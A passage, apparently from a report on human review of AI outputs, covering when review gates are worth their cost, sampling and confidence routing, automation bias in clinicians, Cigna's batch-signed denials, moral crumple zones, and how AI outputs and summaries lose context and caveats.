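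The formula also gives the error rate below which review is no longer worth its cost, which is about 0.5% for the housing drafts and about 13% for the parking drafts. So as AI systems improve, the charity could drop review of parking advice long before it dropped review of housing advice. At the original 2% error rate, reviewing the housing drafts would be worthwhile even if the supervisor caught only 15% of the errors. Anthropic's waiver for wholly favourable decisions is consistent with the formula, because *L* is usually small for those decisions.

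### What the formula leaves out

A claimant who is legally entitled to a human decision keeps that right even though the average review costs the agency £34 more than it saves.

The formula also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Suppose a company runs the housing service, and a wrong answer costs the tenant £20,000 but the company only £500 in handling the complaint. If the company counts only its own losses, it will get the same result as for parking and remove the gate, leaving most of the risk with the tenant, who had no say in the calculation. An organisation should therefore use the client's loss for *L*, even though that loss will never appear in the organisation's accounts.

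Rare disasters are hard to include because nobody has seen enough of them to estimate their frequency. Suppose one draft in 100,000 would cause a loss of £10 million. That adds £100 to the expected loss from every draft, so a supervisor who caught 60% of such cases would save £60 per draft, which alone would justify her £40. But a charity that has sent 5,000 drafts has about a 95% chance of never having seen such a case, and would probably estimate the risk as zero. An average also treats one loss of £10 million the same as 10,000 losses of £1,000, although only the single large loss is likely to close the charity.

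The numbers don't need to be exact. If a review is worth £180 on one set of guesses and £90 on a more pessimistic set, the decision is the same. But if the value turns negative when the assumed error rate drops from 2% to 1%, the charity needs to measure its error rate.

### Checking a sample

The usual way to measure the error rate is to check a random sample of drafts. If the charity checks 300 drafts and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of all drafts were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. When a sample has no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of drafts checked. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the charity would therefore need to check about 3,000 drafts and find no errors.

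This works only if the sample is random and the checker finds every error. If she finds only 60% of them, the same 300 clean checks support a limit of about 1.7%. The sample should therefore get a slower, more thorough check than items get in the daily review.

A sample with no errors can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If only ten of the 300 drafts were for housing association tenants, finding no errors in those ten would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 26% for that group. The charity should take a separate sample for any group whose rules differ.

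Canada has used sampling instead of full review at its lowest impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one Level I benefits system describes random manual checks of claims where the department expected no change in payment. Officers would otherwise be least likely to look at these claims. If a client asks about their file, an officer recalculates the claim.

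### Routing by the model's confidence

A system can also attach a confidence score to each output, so that a person reviews only the doubtful ones. This method depends on the scores being well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 94% of the answers scored at 94% are correct.

Suppose a wrong draft costs the charity £5,000 and a wrongly changed one costs £500. The model gives 800 of 1,000 drafts a 99% chance of being correct and the other 200 a 94% chance. If these scores are accurate, the first group contains 8 errors and the second contains 12. Reviewing a draft loses about £15 in the first group and gains about £135 in the second. The charity therefore gains about £27,000 by reviewing only the second group, compared with £15,000 by reviewing everything.

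If the scores don't predict errors and 2% of each group is wrong, the doubtful group contains only 4 errors. The value falls to about £3,000, and 16 errors go out unreviewed. The charity can discover this only by checking a random sample of the confident drafts.

Routing is also a poor way to save effort when the stakes are high. With the original housing figures, reviewing even a draft rated at 99% is worth about £60. In such cases, the scores are more useful for deciding which drafts the supervisor should read first.

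A model can be confident for reasons unrelated to the client's case. It may confidently give the old arrears threshold because most of the pages it was trained on predate May 2026. Its confidence may also be justified for the question the tenant asked but not for her case, because she left out that her landlord is a council.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that data protection law also affects the design of selective review. If a person reviews only the doubtful cases, the confident ones may count as solely automated decisions. In the UK, the safeguards for automated decisions would then apply to everyone in the confident group.

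Canada's immigration department saves time by using rules to route applications, but involves an officer in every case. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, one system automatically approves the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications from overseas. Officers developed some of the system's rules. An officer then assesses whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

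### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. In the housing example, the first supervisor misses 8 of the 20 errors. If the second catches 60% of those, she finds about 5 more and about 3 get through. If she also costs £40 and wrongly changes 1% of correct drafts, her review is worth about £36 per draft, compared with £180 for the first supervisor's.

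If the two supervisors trained together, read the same file and trust the same guide, they will tend to miss the same errors. If the second supervisor finds only 2 of the 8 remaining errors, her review costs the charity about £20 more per draft than it saves.

The two people are less likely to make the same mistake if they have different jobs. One could check the law against its sources while the other phones the tenant to confirm the facts. They should also reach their conclusions separately, because someone who sees "approved" at the top of a draft has less reason to look hard. For peer review, Canada's guide says several experts may combine their findings in one report at Levels II and III, but it requires at least two independent reports at Level IV.

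### Automated checks

Software can check some things more cheaply and reliably than a person can. The simplest checks follow fixed rules. A program can confirm that a date is in the future, that a column of rent payments adds up, or that a cited article exists, though not that the article supports the claim. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, such checks could have flagged the repeated $34 million values and stopped any recommendation whose fields all read "not found".

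Such checks cost almost nothing to run, so they can be worth using even where human review is not. Suppose a rule catches 20% of the errors in the parking drafts, never rejects a correct draft, and costs a penny per draft. It would be worth about £2 per draft, while a supervisor's review would lose £34.

A second AI model can look for errors that no fixed rule covers, but its results depend heavily on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench*, an older model given a more aggressive prompt caught 55.6% of weak proposals, up from 5.4%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the strong ones, up from none.

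Those rates can go into the formula, although they come from research proposals and a newer model might do much better. If the charity let such a checker reject housing drafts without human review, each check with the standard prompt would be worth about £22. The aggressive version would catch ten times as many errors but lose about £280 per draft, because it would also reject a quarter of the good ones.

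The aggressive version becomes useful if it only chooses which drafts a person reads. Out of 1,000 drafts, it would flag about 262, including 11 of the 20 wrong ones. A supervisor who caught 60% of the wrong drafts she read would correct about 7. If she picked 262 drafts at random, she would correct about 3. Reading all 1,000 would still be best for housing advice, since she would correct 12, but many charities could not spare the time.

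Whether an automated check can replace the human depends on the task. When a question has a fixed rule and a complete file, as in Posner and Saran's choice-of-law test, a person who overruled the model would usually make the result worse. The best model in *TASTE* did only modestly better than guessing, so it would be a weak substitute for a person choosing between projects.

An AI checker can also share the drafting model's mistakes, especially if the same model does both jobs. If both learned the old arrears threshold, the checker will approve the error. The charity can test for this by planting known mistakes in some drafts and counting how many the checker finds. It should include mistakes about recent changes in the law as well as obvious slips, and give the checker a current source to compare against.

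### When to tighten or remove a gate

The charity should write down what evidence would change the gate before it launches the service, when nobody has a backlog to clear. It can start from the break-even error rates, below which review is no longer worthwhile. For the parking drafts that rate is about 13%, and 21 random checks that find no errors would support an error rate below it. For the housing drafts it is 0.5%, which would take about 600 such checks.

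The supervisor's record of approvals cannot replace those checks, because a low number of corrections may mean that the drafts are good or that she has stopped reading them. Someone else should examine a random sample of what she approved. If the sample is clean, the charity can check some drafts each month instead of reviewing every one. It should not stop checking altogether, because then it could not tell if the error rate rose again.

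The people who would save money by removing a gate should not decide alone whether to remove it. In Canada, both the directive's 2023 text and the 2024 proposal require the head of the department to approve the launch of a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a Level IV system. A charity could seek its trustees' approval before ending full review of anything that might lead to an eviction.

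The charity should need less evidence to tighten the review gate than to loosen it. One error in a sample of 300 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%, more than three times the limit for housing. If that error could have led to someone losing her home, the charity should go back to reviewing every housing draft until it understands the cause. If the queue grows faster than the supervisor can clear it, the charity should send fewer drafts through the AI system or find another reviewer.

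Some changes to an AI system should lead an organization to reconsider its review gate even if nobody has found an error. Canada's scope guide treats a system as new when a department upgrades its analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of clients or uses it for another service, and the department must then redo the assessment. Security patches, routine maintenance and retraining that leaves the system's functioning much the same are exempt. The exemption for retraining is the hardest to apply, because a department may need to test the retrained model to learn whether it behaves differently. A charity that rents its model from an AI company has the same problem each time the company releases a new version.

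The guide's examples all concern changes to the system or its use, but a change in the law can be just as important. If a charity had checked 600 drafts in April 2026 without finding an error, it would still have needed a new sample for its advice on arrears once the eviction threshold changed on 1 May, even though the software had not changed.

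## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The calculation for the advice charity assumed that its supervisor would catch 60% of the wrong drafts. In experiments, reviewers have often done worse. Most involve doctors, because researchers can test them on cases with known answers. Comparable trials of lawyers are hard to find. The closest is the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which some law students who used AI handed in work containing fabrications.

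### When the AI is wrong

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, psychologists first described automation bias in pilots. The review's clearest estimate of the bias's size comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

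Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

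Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since half of the cases were unaltered, the gap on the altered ones was probably about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from not getting good advice rather than from following bad advice.

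These studies included far more AI errors than a good system makes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 readings and improved in more. Only 12 of the 32 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. The total harm was small partly because the AI made so few mistakes that pathologists could adopt.

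Evidence from real clinics is also fairly reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which counts against wholesale copying. However, this comparison would not detect a doctor who missed an occasional error, and the researchers had not planted any mistakes to check for.

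### Why reviewers miss errors

Time pressure makes people less likely to check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people skip independent verification more often when they have a lot to think about. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

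**Rare errors** give a reviewer little reason to stay alert. If 2% of the charity's drafts are wrong, its supervisor reads about 49 sound ones for each bad one, and every sound draft makes the next check feel less necessary. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built participants' trust with only ten correct suggestions. In Qazi's trial, every second case contained an error, which gave reviewers more chances to become suspicious. Catch rates from such trials may therefore be higher than in everyday work.

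Fluent text probably adds to the problem, because a confident explanation can make a weak conclusion look well founded. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly.

**Anchoring** means the first answer a person sees pulls her judgement towards it. A supervisor who opens a draft that says "you may withhold rent" starts looking for reasons it might be right. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, but were more open to wrong suggestions that appeared early and with little help interpreting them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports a sign of overreliance in a test where suggestions arrived while doctors were still questioning the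 patient.

Reviewers who catch an error may **lack the authority** to correct it. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, the acting chair wanted to keep many of the grants listed for cancellation, but two DOGE officials overruled him. Experiments seldom reproduce this problem, because participants can change any answer without going against a manager.

Reviewers also cannot detect some errors by looking at a single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made decisions with AI support. Some received advice from an AI system designed to be fair and others from a generic one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded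 that human oversight may even perpetuate it.

Using the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions more than adding the reviewer did, but it didn't reduce bias over nationality. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time may find a reasonable explanation for each rejection. She would need the figures for several hundred applicants to notice that the system rejects women more often.

### Better than a person, worse than the AI

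In most research so far, human reviewers have not caught enough errors to make the final result better than the AI's own. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

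The same team has repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall in the team's 2024 analysis was 0.23.

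These averages cover many ways of working with AI, from joint writing to medical diagnosis, and the results varied widely. The newer analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to test older models. The analysis gives a general reason to doubt that adding a person improves accuracy, but it cannot show whether a particular review step does.

Human reviewers can fall short by ignoring good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access either asked it the wrong questions or did not accept its answers.

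Doctors have gained more from AI in newer trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. Neither way of using it clearly beat the AI alone.

### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

A reviewer makes the result worse when she introduces more errors than she corrects. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could make wrong.

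In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's answers led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to change 23 answers from right to wrong.

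The published counts also make it possible to treat the doctors as reviewers of CORA's answers:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, or about 34%. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, or about 10%. Overall, 17.4% of the doctors' final decisions were wrong, compared with 12.5% if CORA had decided alone. With the same two rates, the doctors would improve on an AI system only if it was wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

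This calculation is slightly unfair to the doctors. They were answering exam questions without a patient to examine, and nobody had told them to change CORA's answer only for a strong reason. If they had caught the same errors but changed only 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, the final error rate would have been about 10%, lower than CORA's. A review gate can discourage mistaken changes by requiring the reviewer to name the fact or source that justifies each change, as long as rejecting an answer doesn't take so much work that she stops doing it.

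### What Microsoft tested

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported one of the largest gaps yet between an AI system and doctors. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

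The test was harder than a written exam. In the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the AI or the doctor had to ask questions and order tests one step at a time. A separate language model held the case file and revealed only what they asked for. MAI-DxO could therefore look for missing facts, which the chatbot in the Leeds example failed to do. A real patient is less dependable than a case file, because she may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question.

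The doctors were not specialists. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) counts 304 journal cases and notes that hospitals would normally pass such patients to specialists or a team. It also reports that doctors who could not look anything up scored 22%, so textbooks and internet searches raised their accuracy by 14 points. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, plan to study the system with real patients.

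The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO diagnosed these simulated cases far better than generalists working without it. It did not test generalists reviewing MAI-DxO's answers, and we can't infer from the 36% how well they would do that, because a doctor might recognise a correct diagnosis that she would never have thought of herself.

A reviewer would have little room for error, however. MAI-DxO would get 17 of every 100 of the hardest cases wrong. If she corrected a fifth of those, she would add three or four right diagnoses, but wrongly changing four of the other 83 would cancel that gain. Before a hospital that required her approval claimed that her review made patients safer, it would need to know how many wrong diagnoses she corrected and how many right ones she changed.

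### Reasons to keep a weaker reviewer

A person who is less accurate than the AI overall may still have facts that the AI lacks. A housing supervisor might remember that the tenant's landlord is a council, or hear by phone that bailiffs are coming on Thursday. Such facts are her advantage over the AI, so she should use the review to look for them instead of redoing its legal reasoning.

Unusual cases are another reason for human review. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The study doesn't show that loan officers judge those cases more accurately than current AI. But someone with the authority to depart from the usual criteria can help an applicant whose income looks irregular only because she has just returned from maternity leave.

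Accountability may justify having a human reviewer even where review doesn't improve accuracy. Someone has to explain a refusal to the person it affects, correct it if it is wrong, and accept the consequences. An AI system can draft the explanation but cannot lose a licence or pay compensation.

The reviewer's job differs somewhat with each of these reasons. A reviewer who supplies missing facts needs to speak to the client, and one who takes responsibility needs the power to refuse. Neither has to second-guess every medical or legal conclusion.

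### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna had a review process that left its doctors with almost nothing to do. Its PXDX system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for it. When a claim did not match the list, the system sent it to a Cigna doctor for denial. The system used a fixed list made more than a decade earlier and was much simpler than today's AI.

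Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed the PXDX denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one of them said. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

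Together, those denials would have taken about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time. The hypothetical benefits officer who confirmed 200 decisions in a morning spent 60 times as long on each one as Cigna's doctors did.

Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in one patient, Nick van Terheyden, who was a doctor himself. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

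Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also stressed that reviews took place after treatment, so a refusal to pay did not deny anyone care. In a later ProPublica article, Cigna said it welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators and correct "mischaracterizations". Two members of its health plans sued in California over the system, according to The Hospitalist, and Cigna called their lawsuit "highly questionable".

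Cigna's point about routine payments has some merit. An insurer can safely use a fixed list to approve a cheap test that matches the diagnosis, and making a doctor read every such claim would waste money. The case for careful review is much stronger when the insurer denies a claim. If the former employees are right, having doctors sign the denials did not help find patients like van Terheyden, but it let Cigna send letters that appeared to carry a doctor's judgement.

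### Can a bad review be worse than none?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (first posted in 2021) examines 41 policies. It argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. A government can buy a system it would otherwise have to reject, promise that an official will check each result, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

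Green wants institutions to take more responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need approval to proceed.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the official to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame although she had little control over what the system did.

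Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a nearby tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this account left out the poor design of the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring faults.

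She sees the same risk in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, after driving itself for almost 20 minutes. Nobody can take in a warning, look up and brake in that time.

Office reviewers can also be held responsible for errors they had no time to catch. Anthropic's policy makes the reviewer responsible for a recommendation's accuracy but sets no minimum time for checking it. An employer could give a reviewer 200 cases in a morning, then blame her for signing off on a recommendation that led to a claimant losing their home.

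One reply to Green is that bad results from some reviewers do not show that review cannot work. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and an accurate system seldom made pathologists' judgments worse. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency could keep human oversight if it could show that the oversight worked. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine about the draft AI Act similarly argues that the law should require tests of human oversight.

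Institutional approval also cannot replace every individual check, and Canada's rules for high-impact systems require both.

Elish's argument does not excuse every reviewer either. The lawyers who filed invented cases could have looked them up, and no employer's software stopped them. They had the time and authority that the operators in Elish's examples lacked, so courts were right to hold them responsible. Her argument applies much better to the benefits officer. The agency that set the officer's workload should answer for errors that nobody could find in 72 seconds, and it should keep a record of who set that workload.

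### Which remedies work?

The best evidence supports warnings that help reviewers decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Like Qazi's trial, it used six cases and planted errors in three of the AI's recommendations, but these recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on the average rating from three models from other companies or model families.

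The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial doesn't show how much of it came from the traffic light and how much from the general accuracy figure. The other models may also make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, which is a risk with any AI checker.

**Linked evidence** helps reviewers correct their own errors but can also make them more likely to accept the AI's. When CORA was right and doctors had been wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and doctors had been right, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions without an apparently supportive citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one.

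Those numbers are small, and the experiment does not show whether links are better than no links, because every doctor saw citations. A link saves the reviewer from searching for a source, but she must still read the source, as with *Lee-Parker v Izzet*.

Explaining the AI's answers has also had mixed results. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but the studies differed in many other ways that could account for this. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

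**Judging first** is meant to prevent anchoring by having the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. It protects only partially. All the doctors in Chanda's experiment answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA disagreed and was wrong. In Everett's trial, doctors improved with either order. Judging first in full also takes nearly as long as working without AI. In a quicker version, which these trials did not test, the supervisor would read the tenant's message and write one line, such as "no, keep paying", before opening the draft.

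**Training** has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Qazi's doctors had 20 hours of it and still did much worse with flawed advice. The trial did not include untrained doctors, who might have done even worse, so it shows only that this training was not enough. Other researchers have suggested that doctors benefit more from AI when they get training along with access, but a doctor can learn to use good advice without learning to spot bad advice.

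**Smaller caseloads** ought to help reviewers catch errors, given what is known about time pressure, but none of these trials varied the number of cases. *AI Consilium* provides some indirect evidence. It reports that in a second trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. Employers who use AI may therefore have to choose between better decisions and faster ones.

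Researchers have so far used **planted errors** to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, and an organisation can do the same. It is unclear whether regular use would also keep reviewers alert. The charity could mix known mistakes into the supervisor's queue, with software that stops them from reaching a client, and compare her catch rate on days with 60 drafts and days with 30. About 80 planted errors under each workload would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 80%. The charity should also plant some correct drafts that look odd, to find out how often she wrongly changes a correct answer.

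Splitting the work may do more than any of these. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. The finding is exploratory, since researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that suited it. For the charity, splitting the work would mean letting the AI draft the legal explanation from a current source while the supervisor rings the tenant to ask who her landlord is, what he has sent her and whether she has already stopped paying.

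## What goes wrong when an AI output is used outside its intended context?

An AI output that is right the first time someone uses it can be wrong the next time, even if the text is the same. If a supervisor phones a tenant and then corrects the AI's draft letter, she has approved it only for that tenant. If a colleague sends the same letter to another tenant a month later, nobody has checked whether it is true for the second tenant, who may rent from a council, owe more, or have a court date.

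### How an output loses its context

Lawyers sometimes call a claim "arguable" when they think it will probably lose. A solicitor who reads the word in an accurate AI-drafted memo knows this, but a client who gets a copy may wrongly conclude that she has a good case.

Suppose the Leeds charity approves a leaflet telling private tenants that a court must order possession once they owe three months' rent, and a tenants' group in Cardiff copies it. Wales has its own tenancy law, and owing two months' rent can be enough there. A Cardiff tenant who read the leaflet and owed ten weeks' rent would think she was safer than she is.

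The leaflet would also have been wrong in Leeds before 1 May 2026. Some such changes are easy to foresee. Benefit rates usually change every April, so anyone can predict when a letter quoting them will go out of date. But a court ruling can make the same letter wrong without notice.

People also mistake drafts for finished work. A charity manager asks an AI system for a first draft of a grant application, and the system fills a gap in the budget with a figure of £18,000 for scaffolding. She replies "looks good", meaning the structure. Her colleague takes this as approval of the figures and submits the application.

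A screening flag is most harmful when someone treats it as a final decision, as officials did with the humanities grants. Suppose a council screens 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The system flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, another 495. This works well as a screen, because investigators can read 585 files instead of 10,000. But if the council stopped payments based on the flags alone, about 85% of the people it cut off would be honest.

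People often drop caveats when they shorten a text. For example, "Tenants can deduct repair costs from rent" states the permission in the *Lee-Parker* rule without any of its conditions.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on what happens when the reader changes comes from medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave doctor-written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

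When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Communication failed in both directions. Participants often left out details the model needed because they did not know which ones mattered. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and participants couldn't tell which to believe. Two people who described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice. Bean and colleagues also tested the models with simulated patients, but the results did not predict the failures with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about MAI-DxO's scores too, which came from a simulated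 case file.

All three models date from 2024, and a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and human participants is hard to find. Newer tests without participants have mixed results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds to a report that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. It ran 60 of the same cases through six frontier models in four formats, keeping the facts constant, and concluded that the test format affects the answers. It also points out that in tests with carefully written cases, the work of triage "has already been performed by whoever authored the prompt", but a frightened person at home has to do that work herself.

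Current models do not always warn users that a request may be missing important information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of users' final messages to test whether models would detect the gap. In one example, GPT-5.5 received only a request for a three-month plan for mild postnatal depression, and wrote the plan without acknowledging that important facts might be missing. In another, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected the cut but gave a confident answer anyway, although a clinician might have accepted that answer. These examples do not show how common the failure is, and the judge that identified them was also GPT-5.5.

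### Summaries that claim more than their source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts to measure how caveats are lost. They looked for three changes: a finding about particular patients becoming a claim about patients in general, a past-tense result becoming a present-tense fact, and a description becoming a recommendation.

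One study found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It found no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. After a plain request, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, and 87 did when the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o also did worse with that prompt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why the instruction made some summaries worse. Experts' summaries of full articles for a medical digest were not significantly broader than the originals, and the odds of a broad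 conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in the experts'.

The study counts grammatical changes, some of which are harmless. For example, "Smoking causes cancer" is in the present tense and needs no qualification. The human summaries were written by specialists for other specialists, so their writers had little reason to exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. The method is still useful because a reviewer can check any summary in a minute or two by comparing its main conclusion with the source's and looking for missing limits.

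### Do disclaimers change what people do?

AI companies once relied heavily on disclaimers that a chatbot is not a professional. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The study counted only explicit statements, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", so an answer without a disclaimer could still have suggested seeing a doctor.

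The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, still included disclaimers in 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers, and a simple average across the four models and three types of image is about 10%.

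The old disclaimers were also poorly matched to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can poison someone.

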